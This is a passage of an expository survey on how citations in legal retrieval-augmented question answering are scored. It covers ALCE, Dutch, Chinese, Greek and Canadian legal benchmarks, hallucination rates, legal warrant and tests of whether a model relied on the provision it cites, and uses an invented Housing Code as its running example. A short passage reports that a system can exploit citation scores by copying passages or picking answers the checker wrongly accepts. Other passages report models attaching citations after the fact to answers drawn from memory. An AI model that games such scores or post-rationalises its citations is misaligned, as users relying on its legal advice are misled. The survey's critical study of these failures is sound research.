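The usual definitions come from ALCE, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE divides an answer into sentences and checks each one with an entailment model. A sentence's *citation recall* is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise.

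*Citation precision* applies to each citation. A citation scores 0 if the sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which means that both of these conditions hold:

- The cited passage does not entail the sentence on its own.
- The other citations entail the sentence without it.

Every other citation scores 1. An answer's recall is the average score of its sentences, and its precision is the average score of its citations. The table applies these definitions to claims about the invented Housing Code.

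| Claim | Cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A student can end the lease on two months' notice" | Article 12 | 1 | 1/1 |
| The same | Articles 12 and 14 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "If the landlord receives a student's notice on 10 March, the lease ends on 31 May" | Articles 12 and 31 | 1 | 2/2 |
| The same | Article 12 | 0 | 0/1 |
| "A student must send a registered letter" | Article 31 | 0 | 0/1 |

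The date of 31 May follows only from Articles 12 and 31 together, so both citations count. The claim about the registered letter fails because it matches only the old version of Article 31.

These claims mention a student because Article 12 gives the right they describe only to lessees in higher education. The sample answer included the sentence "You can leave at any time on two months' notice", but nothing in the article shows that "you" are such a lessee. ALCE checks a sentence against the cited passages without the question, so a strict checker would reject this correct advice.

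Gao and colleagues found that the automatic decisions matched human ones in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision is harder partly because the entailment model outputs only yes or no, so it cannot indicate partial support. For example, a decree might repeat the rules of Articles 12 and 31, and an answer might cite all three texts for "A student can give two months' notice by email". The decree alone supports the whole sentence, so ALCE marks both articles as irrelevant, although each supports half of it.

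A system can also exploit the scores. An answer that copies Article 14 and cites it has perfect recall and precision but is useless to someone who wants to move out, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. In one experiment, the team generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of Wikipedia questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. Almost half of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing answers that the checker wrongly accepted.

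### Comparing citations with the experts' choice

Redelaar, van Drie and colleagues (2024), in *Attributed Question Answering for Preconditions in the Dutch Law*, replaced the entailment test with gold articles. They wrote 102 questions about legal conditions, such as when a court can end a parent's custody. To do this, they searched Dutch laws for phrases like "only if", turned the rules they found into questions and had a legal expert check the results. The corpus has 22,462 articles, split into chunks of at most 150 words.

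Each reader received three chunks and had to write an answer and then list the chunks it had used. Here, citation recall is the share of gold articles that the reader cited, and precision is the share of its citations that are gold.

| Reader | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answers citing at least one gold article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 62% | 78% |
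| Llama-3-8B, adapted to Dutch | 24% | 27% | 37% |
| GEITje-7B, adapted to Dutch | 15% | 19% | 23% |

Retrieval explains part of the low recall. The three chunks contained about 70 to 73% of the gold articles (a range because the study names two different versions of its retriever for this experiment), so GPT-4o cited roughly three quarters of those it received. The open models did much worse with the same chunks.

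Redelaar and colleagues call their method more precise than ALCE's, but theirs checks whether an answer cites the gold articles, while ALCE's checks whether the cited text entails the claim. If a reader wrongly claims that a student must give six months' notice and cites Article 12, it gets full marks for citing a gold article, though an entailment check would find the error. Entailment gives full marks to a reader that correctly explains the return of the deposit and cites Article 9, even when the question is about something else, which a comparison with the gold articles would show. That comparison also cannot settle whether a citation to another article is wrong. Nearly a third of GPT-4o's citations were not gold, yet a language model that compared its answers with the expert-checked ones gave them 0.93 out of 1 for factual consistency. Some of those citations may have been valid alternatives.

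### Scores designed for legal answers

Several groups have adapted these ideas to law. *CitaLaw* (2024) uses mainly Chinese sources. Its answers for laypeople cite articles of law, and its answers for practitioners also cite earlier cases. It scores both the whole answer and the parts of its legal syllogism, the argument that applies a rule to facts to reach a result. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists these parts as the circumstances, the illegal act and the legal decision. An answer can then lose points for misstating the facts even if its result is right.

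LegalHalBench, from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), contains 1,988 Chinese questions. It measures the share of cited statutes that exist, the share that are relevant and the share of legal claims that are true. In an answer to the student's question, citing the nonexistent Article 47 would lower the share of statutes that exist, citing Article 14 would lower the share that are relevant, and claiming that notice takes six months would lower the share of claims that are true.

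All three figures can be perfect even when the cited provision doesn't support the claim. Take the answer "Send the notice by letter or email (Article 12)". The claim is true, and Article 12 exists and is relevant. But Article 12 doesn't mention email. It only refers to Article 31, which contains the rule.

RePASs, which Gokhan and colleagues published in 2024, also measures whether an answer is complete. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, note that it covers only financial regulations from the Gulf. It combines three averages between 0 and 1:

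RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how strongly the source passages entail the sentences of the answer, and C how strongly they contradict them. O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. An answer that gives the student's notice period but omits how to send the notice would lose points on O. As with ALCE, copying the passages would produce a nearly perfect score.

### Can a language model grade like a lawyer?

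A researcher can ask a language model to grade the whole answer instead of testing entailment sentence by sentence. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) compared such model judges with two Greek lawyers. The benchmark has 310 questions from Greek bar examinations. Each prompt contains the whole chapters in which the gold articles appear, about 62,000 tokens on average, so the benchmark tests reading but not search.

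The lawyers graded five models' answers to each of 87 questions, giving separate marks from 1 to 10 for the facts, the cited articles and the legal analysis. Seven models, including one of those five, then graded the same answers using two prompts. The simple prompt contained the official solution and general criteria. The more detailed one also contained a copy of the solution in which the lawyers had highlighted the important passages.

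The team measured agreement between the judge and the lawyers with *soft pairwise accuracy*. For every pair of systems, a statistical test on the lawyers' marks gives a p-value, which expresses how clearly one system beats the other, and the same test on the judge's marks gives a second. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, and the measure is the average score over all pairs. If the lawyers' marks give 0.02 and the judge's give 0.30, the pair scores 0.72.

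| Judge | Simple prompt | With highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The two lawyers agreed with each other at 0.85, so the best judges ranked the systems about as well as a second lawyer would. The highlighted passages helped the stronger judges but made some weaker ones worse.

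This supports using model judges to compare systems, but not to approve individual citations. A judge can be too generous to some answers and too strict with others and still rank the systems correctly. Chlapanis and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to grade 13 systems and found that the mark for cited articles was generally the lowest of the three. Finding the governing article was hard even with the right chapters in the prompt.

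### ClaimRAG-LAW and its categories of claims

Das and colleagues built ClaimRAG-LAW to locate errors more exactly. GPT-4 wrote its questions and answers, and a legal expert checked them. Of the 317 questions, 149 are in English and concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The other 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code. Most are general research questions, and the rest ask for specific facts, contain a false premise or depend on a place or date. They are meant to represent questions from citizens, public officials and legal experts.

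The team combined two retrievers (BM25 and the embedding model E5-Mistral) with four readers (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B). Each reader received ten chunks of 600 tokens. The program RefChecker then split the answers into claims and used GPT-4 to compare the claims with the gold answer and the retrieved chunks.

A claim counts as correct if the gold answer entails it, and a chunk counts as relevant if it entails at least one claim in the gold answer. Suppose the gold answer to the student's question is just "A student can end the lease on two months' notice", and Articles 12 and 31 are in the same chunk.

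| Claim in the answer | In the gold answer? | In a retrieved chunk? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must give two months' notice" | yes | yes | correct |
| "You can send the notice by email" | no | yes, with Article 12 | wrong, from a relevant chunk |
| "The landlord attaches an inventory" | no | yes, in another chunk | wrong, from an irrelevant chunk |
| "You owe one month's rent in compensation" | no | no | hallucinated |

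The published categories for wrong claims found in a chunk are "relevant noise" and "irrelevant noise". Other scores use the same comparisons. *Claim recall* is the share of claims in the gold answer that the retrieved chunks entail, so it measures the retriever. *Faithfulness* is the share of the reader's claims that the chunks entail. Despite its name, it measures whether the chunks support those claims, not whether the reader relied on the chunks to make them.

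Some of the results are below, as percentages of all claims in the answers.

| System | Law | Correct | Wrong, relevant chunk | Wrong, irrelevant chunk | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 49.6 | 47.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| E5 + GPT-4o | GDPR | 59.8 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | Civil code | 66.4 | 28.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4o | Civil code | 69.7 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
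| BM25 + Llama | Civil code | 43.6 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 17.9 |

All eight systems made more wrong claims based on relevant chunks than on irrelevant ones, for both laws. Das and colleagues conclude that readers tend to misinterpret or over-generalise partly relevant text.

The definitions do not support this conclusion. A claim enters the "relevant chunk" category only if the checker found that the chunk entails it. If the checker was right, the reader stated something the law contains but the gold answer omits, like the advice about email, rather than misinterpreting the law. A misreading, such as giving six months instead of two, would not be entailed by any chunk and would count as hallucinated.

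This way of counting penalizes long answers most. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, compared with seven for GPT-4o with E5. A short gold answer cannot cover 18 claims, so many correct additions count as wrong. Das and colleagues rank GPT-4o with E5 first because a higher share of its claims are correct, but this measure may partly reward brevity.

The share of chunks that are relevant also matters. On the GDPR, about three quarters of the chunks that BM25 found were relevant, so most additional claims would come from relevant chunks even if the reader drew on all ten equally. On the civil code, only about 30% were relevant, yet the relevant chunks produced more of the wrong claims than the irrelevant ones did. Readers therefore seem to draw more on relevant chunks, as they should.

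### From errors per claim to errors per answer

Users need to know how often an answer contains an error, not just how many claims are wrong. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli calculated this rate from the same answers. Across the eight systems and two laws, 1.2% to 17.9% of claims were hallucinated, but 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

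The two ranges are compatible because a single bad claim is enough to spoil an answer. If each claim has a probability r of being hallucinated, independently of the others, an answer with m claims contains at least one hallucination with probability

1 − (1 − r)^m

With r = 1.5% and 18 claims, this is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%. The observed share for GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR was 20%. The same calculation for other systems gives the following results.

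| System | Law | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Predicted share of faulty answers | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20% |
| BM25 + GPT-4o | GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 31% |
| E5 + Llama | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8% |
| BM25 + Llama | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 46% |

The prediction is too high where errors cluster in the same answers. For Llama with BM25 on the civil code, 44 of the 77 faulty answers contained two or more hallucinated claims, while for GPT-5 with BM25, 11 of the 14 faulty answers contained only one. Isolated errors are harder for a user to notice because the rest of the answer is supported.

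The calculation also shows that a low rate per claim can be misleading. On the GDPR, Mixtral with BM25 had more than twice GPT-5's rate of hallucinated claims (3.4%), but exactly the same share of its answers was faulty because they were shorter.

The follow-up also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half for each law. GPT-4o again did clearly better than Llama. Das and colleagues conclude that the pattern from the benchmark holds, but the benchmark's best system did not keep its lead. On the civil code, the share of faulty answers from GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 8% to 34%, the same share as for Llama with E5. False premises cannot fully explain the increase, because the share on general research questions also rose, from 10% to 31%. A language model wrote the benchmark's questions from the text of the law, which may have made them unusually easy to answer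 from that text.

### Problems with the published rates

In the ClaimRAG-LAW results on the French civil code, the same retriever has very different claim recall scores with different readers. Claim recall depends only on the gold answers and the retrieved chunks, so it should not change with the reader.

| Retriever | Llama | Mixtral | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.1% | 64.7% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
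| E5 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.3% |

Noise in the checker could plausibly explain the variation of about one point in the E5 figures, but the 25-point gap for BM25 is far too large. Llama and Mixtral most likely received different chunks than the GPT models did, perhaps because the index or search settings changed.

This affects two of the study's findings. Das and colleagues report that BM25 consistently beats E5, but on the civil code it does so only in the runs with GPT models. The two highest hallucination rates, 17.9% for Llama and 16.4% for Mixtral, also come from the runs with poor retrieval. With E5, the same readers had rates of 11.2% and 4.7%. The upper end of the published range may therefore reflect a faulty search run more than the quality of the readers.

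The checker itself makes many mistakes. Das and colleagues gave it 838 claims that the legal expert had labelled as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it or neither. On the GDPR set, the checker found one of the seven contradictions and raised about 37 false alarms, giving an F1 of 4.4% for contradictions. On the civil code set, it found eight of 24 and raised about 25 false alarms, giving an F1 of 28.1%.

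The checker did better at recognising support, with an F1 of 78.6% on the GDPR and 85.7% on the civil code. But it still accepted about a quarter of the claims the expert had not labelled as supported, and rejected 27% of the supported claims on the GDPR and 18% on the civil code. These error rates are much larger than the hallucination rates of 1 to 5% that separate the better systems.

The checker's errors probably make the hallucination rates too low. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the checker finds no support for it in the gold answer or any of the ten chunks. One mistaken acceptance therefore clears a hallucinated claim, while a mistaken rejection has no effect if the checker finds support in another text. The checker used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a newer model might do considerably better.

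Splitting the answers into claims also caused problems. The expert accepted 838 of the 968 extracted claims as valid, or 87%. The study reports about 98%, but that figure covers only 851 of the claims.

Some of the hallucination rates in the follow-up are inconsistent. The main rate counts claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and the "strict" rate counts only contradicted claims. The strict rate should never be higher, since every contradicted claim counts toward both. Yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the main rate for claims is 1.2% and the strict rate is 6.1%. The strict rate is higher in five of the 16 comparisons for claims and in five of the 16 for whole answers.

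The two rates must therefore come from different procedures. The strict count may compare each claim with fewer texts, so a claim that one chunk supports can still count as contradicted by another text. In any case, the strict rates depend on how well the checker detects contradictions, which is its weakest point. Das and colleagues use these rates to argue that GPT-5 is less likely than GPT-4o to contradict the law, but the rates are too unreliable to show this.

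### Scoring legal warrant

Even a perfect entailment checker would accept a claim supported by a repealed provision or by one that does not cover the user's case. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose measuring *legal warrant*, a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

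- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days if a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" and citing the 30-day rule would be wrong for this user, even though the rule is real and on the right subject. The same answer would be right if the opponent were a private company.

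Magesh and colleagues already counted a source that does not apply as misgrounded, but the new proposal records the reason separately. Its labels include direct, inferential and partial support, as well as "out of scope" for a source from the wrong place or time. Article 12 directly supports the claim that a student must give two months' notice. Together with Article 31, it supports the date of 31 May by inference. Article 12 alone only partly supports a claim that the lease ends on 10 May. The old version of Article 31 is out of scope for a notice sent today.

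The proposal also weights errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = Σ w(c) × [c is unsupported, too broad or out of scope] / Σ w(c)

Here w(c) is the weight of claim c, and the bracket is 1 if the claim has one of these faults and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer contains a wrong deadline with a weight of 3 and two correct background statements with a weight of 1 each. The unweighted error is 1/3, but the weighted error is 3/5.

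A separate score covers the whole response. Depending on what is missing, a system should answer, narrow its answer, ask for facts, give a warning, correct a false premise or decline. A refusal with no false claims can still score badly if the system could have given a useful partial answer.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested the labels on six questions. They wrote three answers to each by hand and extracted 42 claim-source pairs. They deliberately used real, on-topic sources in the faulty answers, so the checks for existence and relevance passed, but many of the answers failed on warrant. The trial shows that someone can apply the labels, but not how often real systems make these errors or whether different annotators would agree.

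They also answer several objections to their own proposal, including that existing benchmarks already solve the problem. They reply that LegalHalBench and CitaLaw measure parts of warrant but do not record the date, forum and legal status for every important claim. This description seems right, but it does not show that recording these details would change which system ranks best. They accept that the case for their method would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the outcome.

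The error rates of the commercial research tools are good evidence against the objection that retrieval already solves the problem by giving the model the law. A harder objection is that lawyers often disagree about what the law is. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label such questions as unsettled, keep the annotators' disagreement in the data and reward a system for reporting the conflict. This works if the annotators recognise the dispute, but two annotators may both think an open question is settled.

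The last major objection is the expert time required. They estimate that 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours. With three answers per question, they expect 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and sources, which leaves about five minutes per pair. That might be enough for appeal deadlines under a short set of rules, but it looks optimistic for broader subjects. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, the benchmark of Canadian court decisions, experts needed more than an hour per question just to judge whether the retrieved documents were relevant.

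### Unsupported claims in a Canadian benchmark

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro split the answers of three readers into claims and checked them against the documents. It found that 20% to 29% of the claims were unsupported, depending on the reader and on whether the reader received the gold documents or those found by a search. The researchers then examined 25 unsupported claims from each of two readers.

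| Reader and documents | All claims marked unsupported | Of the sample, actually hallucinated | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, gold documents | 20% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retrieved documents | 23% | 40% | 9% |

The estimated rate is the product of the two columns before it. The benchmark's own estimate is a wider range, from 8% to 29%, with the upper end counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination. All of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. They also exclude any false claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro mistakenly accepted, because the researchers sampled only claims it had rejected.

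The claims that turned out to be acceptable were mostly background statements, conclusions, or summaries that combined several passages and strayed too far from the original wording for the checker. Legal answers need such sentences, so a system that avoided them to improve its score would be less useful.

Some of Gemma's hallucinated claims attributed rules to the wrong document or applied legal tests incorrectly. Others presented a finding about one case as general law, or got a detail wrong, such as confusing "shall not" with "may not". In a statute both phrases normally prohibit something, but in everyday English "may not" can also mean "might not". A tenant could therefore read "The landlord may not keep the deposit" as a possibility rather than a prohibition.

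## Testing whether the model relied on the provision it cites, from 2024

A model may state a rule from memory and then cite a retrieved article that supports the rule, even though the model did not rely on that article. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalisation* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

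### Why well-known statutes invite it

A model is most likely to get the rule from memory when the statute is widely published and discussed, and current models can recall a great deal of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.40 out of 10 with no legal text and 7.78 when it could search the law. All 6,157 sections it cited from memory exist. A model like this would give many correct, well-supported answers whether or not it used the retrieved provisions.

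Answering from memory instead of from the cited provision does no harm until the legislature amends the article. The model may then state the old rule and cite the new text. In the German test of recent amendments, Prior and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5.1, working from memory, reached the right outcome on about 40% of the questions but never with correct legal reasoning. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. The model rarely declined to answer and mostly applied the outdated provisions with confidence.

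A model relying on memory can also favour a newer law over the one that governs the case. China's Civil Code replaced several statutes in 2021, but they still govern many earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of real cases, without statute text, and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Yet when shown a provision, they correctly named the law it came from 88% to 100% of the time.

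A short reminder to consider when events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from 0.13 to 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6 only reached about 0.10. A model can therefore have memorized both versions of a rule and still recall the wrong one. If the student gave notice in November 2024, a model might recommend email even though the retriever correctly supplied the old Article 31, which required a registered letter.

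### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The team then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again.

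An equivalent test on the Housing Code would add the words "two months" to Article 14, which covers furniture. If a model then cites Article 14 for the notice period, it is matching words, because the article still contains no rule on notice.

| Passage that received the phrase | Test questions | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Rated relevant by the model, but not cited before | 702 | 57% |
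| Already cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% in the first row is 116 of the 936 cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This overstates the result, because 57% is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, and ordinary prompts contain no planted phrases. Some of the relevant passages may also have partly supported the phrase already.

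A misplaced citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the fact from the right passage and matched words only when it placed the citations. This is fairly likely for Command R+, which first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The experiment does show that this model often places citations by shallow matching. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool searches for sources only after writing the answer. A system that does this cannot have relied on the sources it finds that way.

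### Tracing a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that a model's output alone cannot establish reliance, and looked at its internal computations instead. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on simple factual questions. Each question ran twice, once with a sentence containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

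Their method, *activation patching*, copies internal values from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Here the output is the gap between the model's score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and its score for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The effect of a copied component is

effect = (patched gap − gap with irrelevant document) / (gap with relevant document − gap with irrelevant document)

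Suppose the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the irrelevant-document run raises its gap from −2 to 1, the effect is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the tendency to cite.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. The question about Uganda was worded identically in both runs, but copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although we would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

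No single component controlled the tendency to cite. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of it, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

van Dort and Heuss then changed the strength of the components they had found. Multiplying the output of some by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. The method is far from a practical repair, though. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, it raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%.

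The design may make the process look shallower than it is. The irrelevant sentence was always about a different subject, so the model could tell the two documents apart just by comparing names. Statutes are harder to tell apart this way, because the word "lessee" occurs in Articles 12, 20 and 31. A model that used the same shortcut on statutes could easily cite the rule on family dwellings to a student. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot say how many came from memory.

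Both this study and the one by Wallat and colleagues used general-knowledge questions and a single model. Researchers have not repeated either on statutes.

### Changing the article

A more direct test is to change the rule in the retrieved article and check whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for any faithful citation, but their experiment did not test it.

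Suppose a student asks when their lease ends, having moved in seven months before the landlord received their notice on 10 March. The prompt includes Article 31 unchanged, and under that article the notice period starts on 1 April.

| Article 12 in the prompt | Answer based on the prompt | Answer based on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two months' notice (original) | 31 May | 31 May |
| Four months' notice | 31 July | 31 May |
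| Two months' notice, but only after a year of tenancy | the student cannot give notice yet | 31 May |
| Original rule in different words | 31 May | 31 May |

The four-month version can separate reliance on the provision from memory, because both lead to 31 May under the original text. The added one-year condition tests whether the model uses more than the number, and the reworded version tests whether its answer stays the same when only the style changes. Outputs vary, so each version needs several runs. Any other passage that repeats the two-month rule has to change too, or the prompt will contain conflicting rules.

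If the model answers "31 May (Article 12)" to the four-month version, it has clearly failed, because the text it cites contradicts its answer. "31 May" without a citation is harder to interpret, since the model may have relied on the original article and answered from memory here only because four months looked wrong.

An answer of 31 July proves that the text can override the model's memory, but not that the model needed the text when the two agreed. Removing Article 12 helps to settle whether it did. If the model still answers "two months", its memory was enough, and the original answer could have come from either source.

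### Altered law against memory

Experiments on general text have produced different results on whether models follow the supplied text or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept to memory 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped names in existing passages, while Xie's used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and the paper attributes the gap to this difference in the quality of the evidence. A crude edit to a statute could therefore make a model seem to rely on the text less than it does.

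*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on European Union law, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without any text, with the correct text, and with a text whose dates, scope or links to other acts had been changed to suggest a wrong answer. The prompt allowed them to disregard text that seemed misleading.

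| Model | No text | Correct text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so three of these models must often have chosen the answer that the altered text suggested. Gemini was right with the correct text and wrong with the altered text on at least 83.5% of the questions (97.5 − 14.0). On at least 56.5%, it was right from memory but wrong when given the altered text. Altering only a fifth of the text lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%.

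Molfetta and colleagues treat this as a weakness and call it citation sycophancy. But a system can only apply an amendment if it follows text that contradicts its memory. A model often cannot tell from the article alone whether the legislature changed the rule or someone corrupted the file, so the operator has to keep the corpus correct.

They also conclude that larger models defer more, but the evidence is weak. GPT-OSS scored about the same with 20 billion and 120 billion weights (13.7% and 13.4%), and the 8-billion-weight Qwen-3 resisted the altered text slightly better than the 4-billion-weight version.

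Real amendments had a smaller effect in NitiBench+. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the sections that a court had applied, either as they stood at the time of the decision or as they stand now. In one case, from 2014, a woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. Siblings were not among the heirs listed in the law until a 2015 amendment added them. One model rejected the claim under the old text and allowed it under the new one.

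The current text lowered the score by 0.45 out of 10 across 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but made no difference across 331 where only the wording had changed. The models therefore responded to the content of the law and not just its phrasing. The loss may have been small because many amendments left the outcome of the case unchanged. Memory probably doesn't explain it, because these models recalled little Thai law. The score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 out of 1, so a check of section numbers would have missed most of the loss.

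*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. The benchmark covers 31 ways of revising an article, such as widening its scope, adding a condition or changing the sentence it imposes, and compares predicted judgments before and after each revision. The five models tested were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Language models adapted better only to changes to the sentence imposed. All the models did worse when a revision was implicit in the new wording.

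The EU questions offered a wrong answer that matched the altered text, whereas models tested on LawShift had to work out the new outcome from the facts. A model that failed may have relied on memory, or it may have read the revised article and reasoned badly. Changing two months to four is probably the easiest kind of edit for a model to follow, so a test that only changes numbers could overstate how much models rely on the provision.

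None of these legal experiments checked, for each claim, whether the model relied on the provision it cited. It is still unknown how often models produce a rule from memory and then attach a statute to it.

### When support is enough

A lawyer might object that it doesn't matter whether the model relied on the provision it cites. If Article 12 is in force, applies to the student and gives two months, the advice is right however the model arrived at it. Lawyers often remember a rule and then look up the section to cite.

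This is a good reply when a competent person checks every claim against the current provision, because they will notice if the model gives an outdated period. Even a model that relies on the article it cites will give a wrong answer if that article has been repealed.

Some systems make this easier to check. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bangladeshi labour law whose components can cite only retrieved provisions. A program confirms that each quotation occurs word for word in the statute. This shows that the quotation is real, but the claim it supports may still come from the model's training rather than the provision. If the legislature raised the student's notice period to four months, an answer could say "two months", quote the words "may terminate the tenancy at any time" from Article 12 and still pass the quotation check.

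The reply is weaker for omissions. Suppose the legislature adds a paragraph to Article 12 that requires students to enclose proof of enrolment with their notice. An answer from memory would leave this out, and a lawyer who only checked the answer's claims could find support for every one. To notice the omission, the lawyer would have to read the whole article with the question in mind.

It fails for a tenant who uses a public chatbot and does not open the article, and for an operator who plans to keep a system current by replacing the text in its index. Checking a thousand answers against the current Article 12 can show that the article supports them, but not that they will change when the article does. The operator can test this in advance with the four-month version, and would need to repeat the test every time the model changes.

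## Cross-references, delegated rules and outdated versions, from 2025

A model that relies fully on the provisions in its prompt can still answer wrongly if one of them is outdated or refers to a provision that the prompt lacks. Most retrievers rank provisions by how closely they resemble the question. But the rule that settles the question may hardly resemble it, and an outdated version of an article usually resembles it about as closely as the current one.

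### The windowless floor

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Korean fire-safety law. Someone asked the National Fire Agency whether an open-air corridor along one side of a 1,015 m² second floor counts towards the floor area when deciding if it is a "windowless floor", which needs extra equipment such as sprinklers.

The decree that implements the fire-safety act closely matches the question. It defines a windowless floor as one whose openings add up to no more than 1/30 of the floor area. But it refers to Article 119 of a different decree, under the Building Act, for how to calculate floor area. That article measures a floor to the centre lines of its walls, columns or similar partitions. The agency replied that the area is measured to those centre lines, not to the inner wall surface, even if the corridor is open to the outside.

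Whether a floor counts as windowless can depend on how floor area is defined. Suppose the corridor takes up 115 m², the rest of the floor takes up 900 m², and the openings total 32 m². If the corridor is included, the limit is 1,015 / 30 = 33.8 m², so the floor is windowless. If it is excluded, the limit is 900 / 30 = 30 m², so the floor is not windowless. A model given only the fire-safety decree has the ratio but not the definition needed to calculate the area.

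Korean regulation has several levels. An act states the principles, and an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and technical standards add the details. Questions often resemble the general text of the act, while the number needed to answer them is in one of the lower levels. Chae and colleagues call this the "statutory retrieval gap". In the windowless floor case, the reference is to another field of law rather than to a lower level.

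### A corpus with its citations

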